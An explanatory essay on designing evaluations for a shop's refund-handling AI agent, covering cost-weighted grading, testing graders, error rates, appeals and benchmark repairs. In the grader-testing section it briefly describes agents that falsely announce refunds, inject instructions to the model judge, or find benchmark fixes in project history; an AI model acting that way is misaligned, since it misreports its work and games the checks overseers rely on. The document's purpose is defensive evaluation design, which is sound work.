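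No test can prove that violations will never happen, so the shop should also program its payment system to reject transfers to the wrong account. The test can then record attempts without anybody losing money.

The list should be short because graders make mistakes. If each rule has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm on each run, 4 rules will produce about 2 false alarms in 600 runs, and 20 rules will produce about 12. An employee should check each alarm before it stops the launch.

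In GDP.pdf, a benchmark on reading long documents, a response passes only if it meets every criterion for its task. There are 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks, or roughly 13 per task. The best score in September was 33.2%. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time would score about the same if its misses were independent. All-or-nothing grading may suit a client who needs a flawless document, but the shop would learn little from a test that failed an agent for one clumsy sentence.

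### Pricing the remaining mistakes

The shop can grade everything else by how much harm each mistake does. Suppose a typical claim is for $40. A wrong refund costs the shop that $40, and a wrong refusal costs it $60 in complaints and lost business. Passing the claim to an employee costs $5 of working time.

| What the agent does | If the claim is valid | If the claim is invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Pays | $0 | −$40 |
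| Refuses | −$60 | $0 |
| Passes it to an employee | −$5 | −$5 |

If the agent could only pay or refuse, it should pay when the claim is more than 40/(40 + 60) = 40% likely to be valid. If it can also pass the claim to an employee, it should pay only above 87.5%, where the expected loss from paying falls below $5. It should refuse only below about 8%, and pass everything in between to the employee.

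With these prices, excessive caution shows up as a loss. An agent that passed all 1,000 messages to employees would lose $5,000. One that passed 200 claims to them and made 10 wrong refunds and 10 wrong refusals would lose $2,000. The International Network's guidance recommends average scores for typical performance and worst-case figures for risk. The shop should therefore report the average loss separately from any violations of the absolute rules.

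A program can check the payment record to see whether the agent paid the right amount. A model judge can assess whether the explanation was clear, using criteria grouped so that politeness doesn't make up for false information. The guidance warns that evaluators who automate grading may be tempted to measure whatever a machine can score easily. It also recommends comparing automated grades with human ones on a representative sample.

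### Trying the grader before the agent

Before testing any agent, the shop should give the grader several different good responses. One might refund the customer with a two-sentence reply, and another might first ask for a missing order number. A third might find that the shop had already paid the refund and explain when it would arrive. If the grader rejects any of these, it is probably checking for one employee's habits.

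The shop should also test the grader on bad responses, starting with an empty one. It should then try simple agents, including one that pays every claim, one that refuses every claim and one that passes every claim to an employee. Another agent should announce a refund without making it, and another should write instructions to the model judge in its message to the customer. After each repair to the grader, the shop should attack it again and rerun it on the good work. CAISI suggests adding checks that the agent doesn't know about. The shop could, for example, read the final bank balance.

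The next step is a small trial with the real agent. The International Network's guidance recommends using a few items for early experiments, 70% to 80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and 20% to 30% for the final test. At those proportions, the shop would need 2,000 to 3,000 messages to have the 600 unseen ones it needs to check its limit of one wrong refund in 200. But the percentages are a rule of thumb, and a shop with fewer messages could adjust its agent on a few hundred and keep 600 for the final test.

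After the test, the shop should publish both of the grader's error rates. Suppose the grader passes 850 runs out of 1,000. Employees check all 150 failures and find that 30 were good. They also check 200 random passes and find 4 bad ones, which suggests about 17 among the 850. The grader therefore rejected about 3.5% of the good runs (30 of 863) and accepted about 12% of the bad ones (17 of 137).

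If the shop reported only that 98% of passes were correct, readers might not realise that about one bad run in eight gets through. With only 4 errors in the sample, the false acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 26%, and the guidance recommends reporting that uncertainty.

### Appeals, repairs and retirement

Even a careful grader needs an appeals process. A developer who disputes a failure should be able to see the task, the transcript and the grader's reasons, and somebody who doesn't know which model is involved should decide the appeal. If the task is private, the evaluator may have to show this material to an independent auditor instead. CAISI gives SWE-bench as an example of how records help. The benchmark publishes logs of the runs on its leaderboard, so after people discovered that agents could find fixes in a project's history, they could check how much this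 had affected the scores.

If an appeal succeeds, the evaluator should correct the grading for every model. Otherwise, if two models each lost 2 points to the same faulty items and only one developer appealed, that developer's model would gain 2 points on the other. Developers also have no reason to appeal a mistaken pass, so relying on appeals alone, like reviewing only rejections, leaves those errors uncorrected. The evaluator also has to check a random sample of passes.

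Humanity's Last Exam invited outsiders to report errors. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* says that this programme ended in March 2025 and that the makers removed the errors people had correctly flagged, leaving 2,500 questions. Many mistakes remained in the exam. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse found incorrect or misleading answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions. The experts who reviewed the questions had spent only a few minutes on each. *HLE-Verified* later found that models' confidence was strongly associated with errors in a question or its answer, which could help reviewers decide which questions to check first.

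In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced Humanity's Last Exam in its index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. It has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% and GPT-6 Astra 64%. Both got 78% on reasoning, so the whole gap came from knowledge, where they scored 58% and 50%. Correcting a question makes it fairer, but a model could still memorise the answer because HLE-Diamond is not a private test.

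Repairs can be much larger than evaluators expect. Epoch AI once re-reviewed a random sample of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, it reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, it released *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Epoch AI recorded the changes with their date and kept the old version available, so readers can tell which problems produced an old score.

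A test that is no longer useful doesn't need repairing. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond in September because leading models had little room left to improve on it, and now lists 14 tests as legacy evaluations. Dropping such tests makes sense for a ranking, which has to tell the best models apart. The shop's test has a different purpose and is still useful when every agent passes. The shop should retire it when the test messages no longer resemble those its customers send, or when an agent may have trained on the test messages.

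The shop could schedule a review of the evaluation in six months, or sooner if the refund policy, the model or the payment software changes. It should also run the old and new versions of the evaluation on the same agents. When Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience, for example, models scored 2 points lower on average, so readers know roughly how much of a later drop could come from the revision.

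### When the procedure breaks down

The procedure may cost more than the shop can save. If an employee needs five minutes to review a run, reviewing 1,000 runs takes about 83 hours, and the shop has to repeat some of this work whenever the agent changes. The shop also has to pay for the runs. Claude Opus 5.5, at its highest effort setting, cost $10.04 per task in the October index. Refunds are simpler than most of those tasks, but at that price the 3,000 runs needed to show a failure rate below one in 1,000 would cost about $30,000. The International Network's guidance leaves open which practices to keep when an evaluator can't afford them all. For a small shop, having an employee approve each refund may be cheaper than testing the agent enough to show that approval is unnecessary.

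New models can also arrive faster than evaluators can test them. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and two other models in September 2026 and had planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October. A six-week review might describe a model that many customers have already replaced. Artificial Analysis held back changes to its index to keep it stable during major launches, then issued an interim update because progress was so fast. The shop can test the absolute rules first and keep an employee in charge of payments until the other results are in.

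Disagreement about harm is harder to resolve. Suppose the shop's finance manager thinks a wrong refusal costs $10, while the customer service manager thinks it costs $160. If a wrong refund costs $40, the finance manager would pay only claims that are more than 80% likely to be valid, and the customer service manager would pay any above 20%. A more informative check also helps here, because fewer claims fall between those two thresholds. If the order record settles most claims beyond doubt, the managers will make nearly all the same decisions even though they disagree about the costs.

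Better evidence helps less with deciding whether to release a model that might help somebody build a weapon. One expert may think a mistaken release is 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken delay, and another 100,000 times. Their pass marks are 99.9% and 99.999%, and no practical set of tests could distinguish between those levels of confidence. The evaluator can still report the ratio at which the decision changes, as in the two-stage example, where reviewing only rejections stopped being worthwhile at a ratio of about 11. Whoever is responsible for the release then has to decide whether their own ratio is higher or lower.
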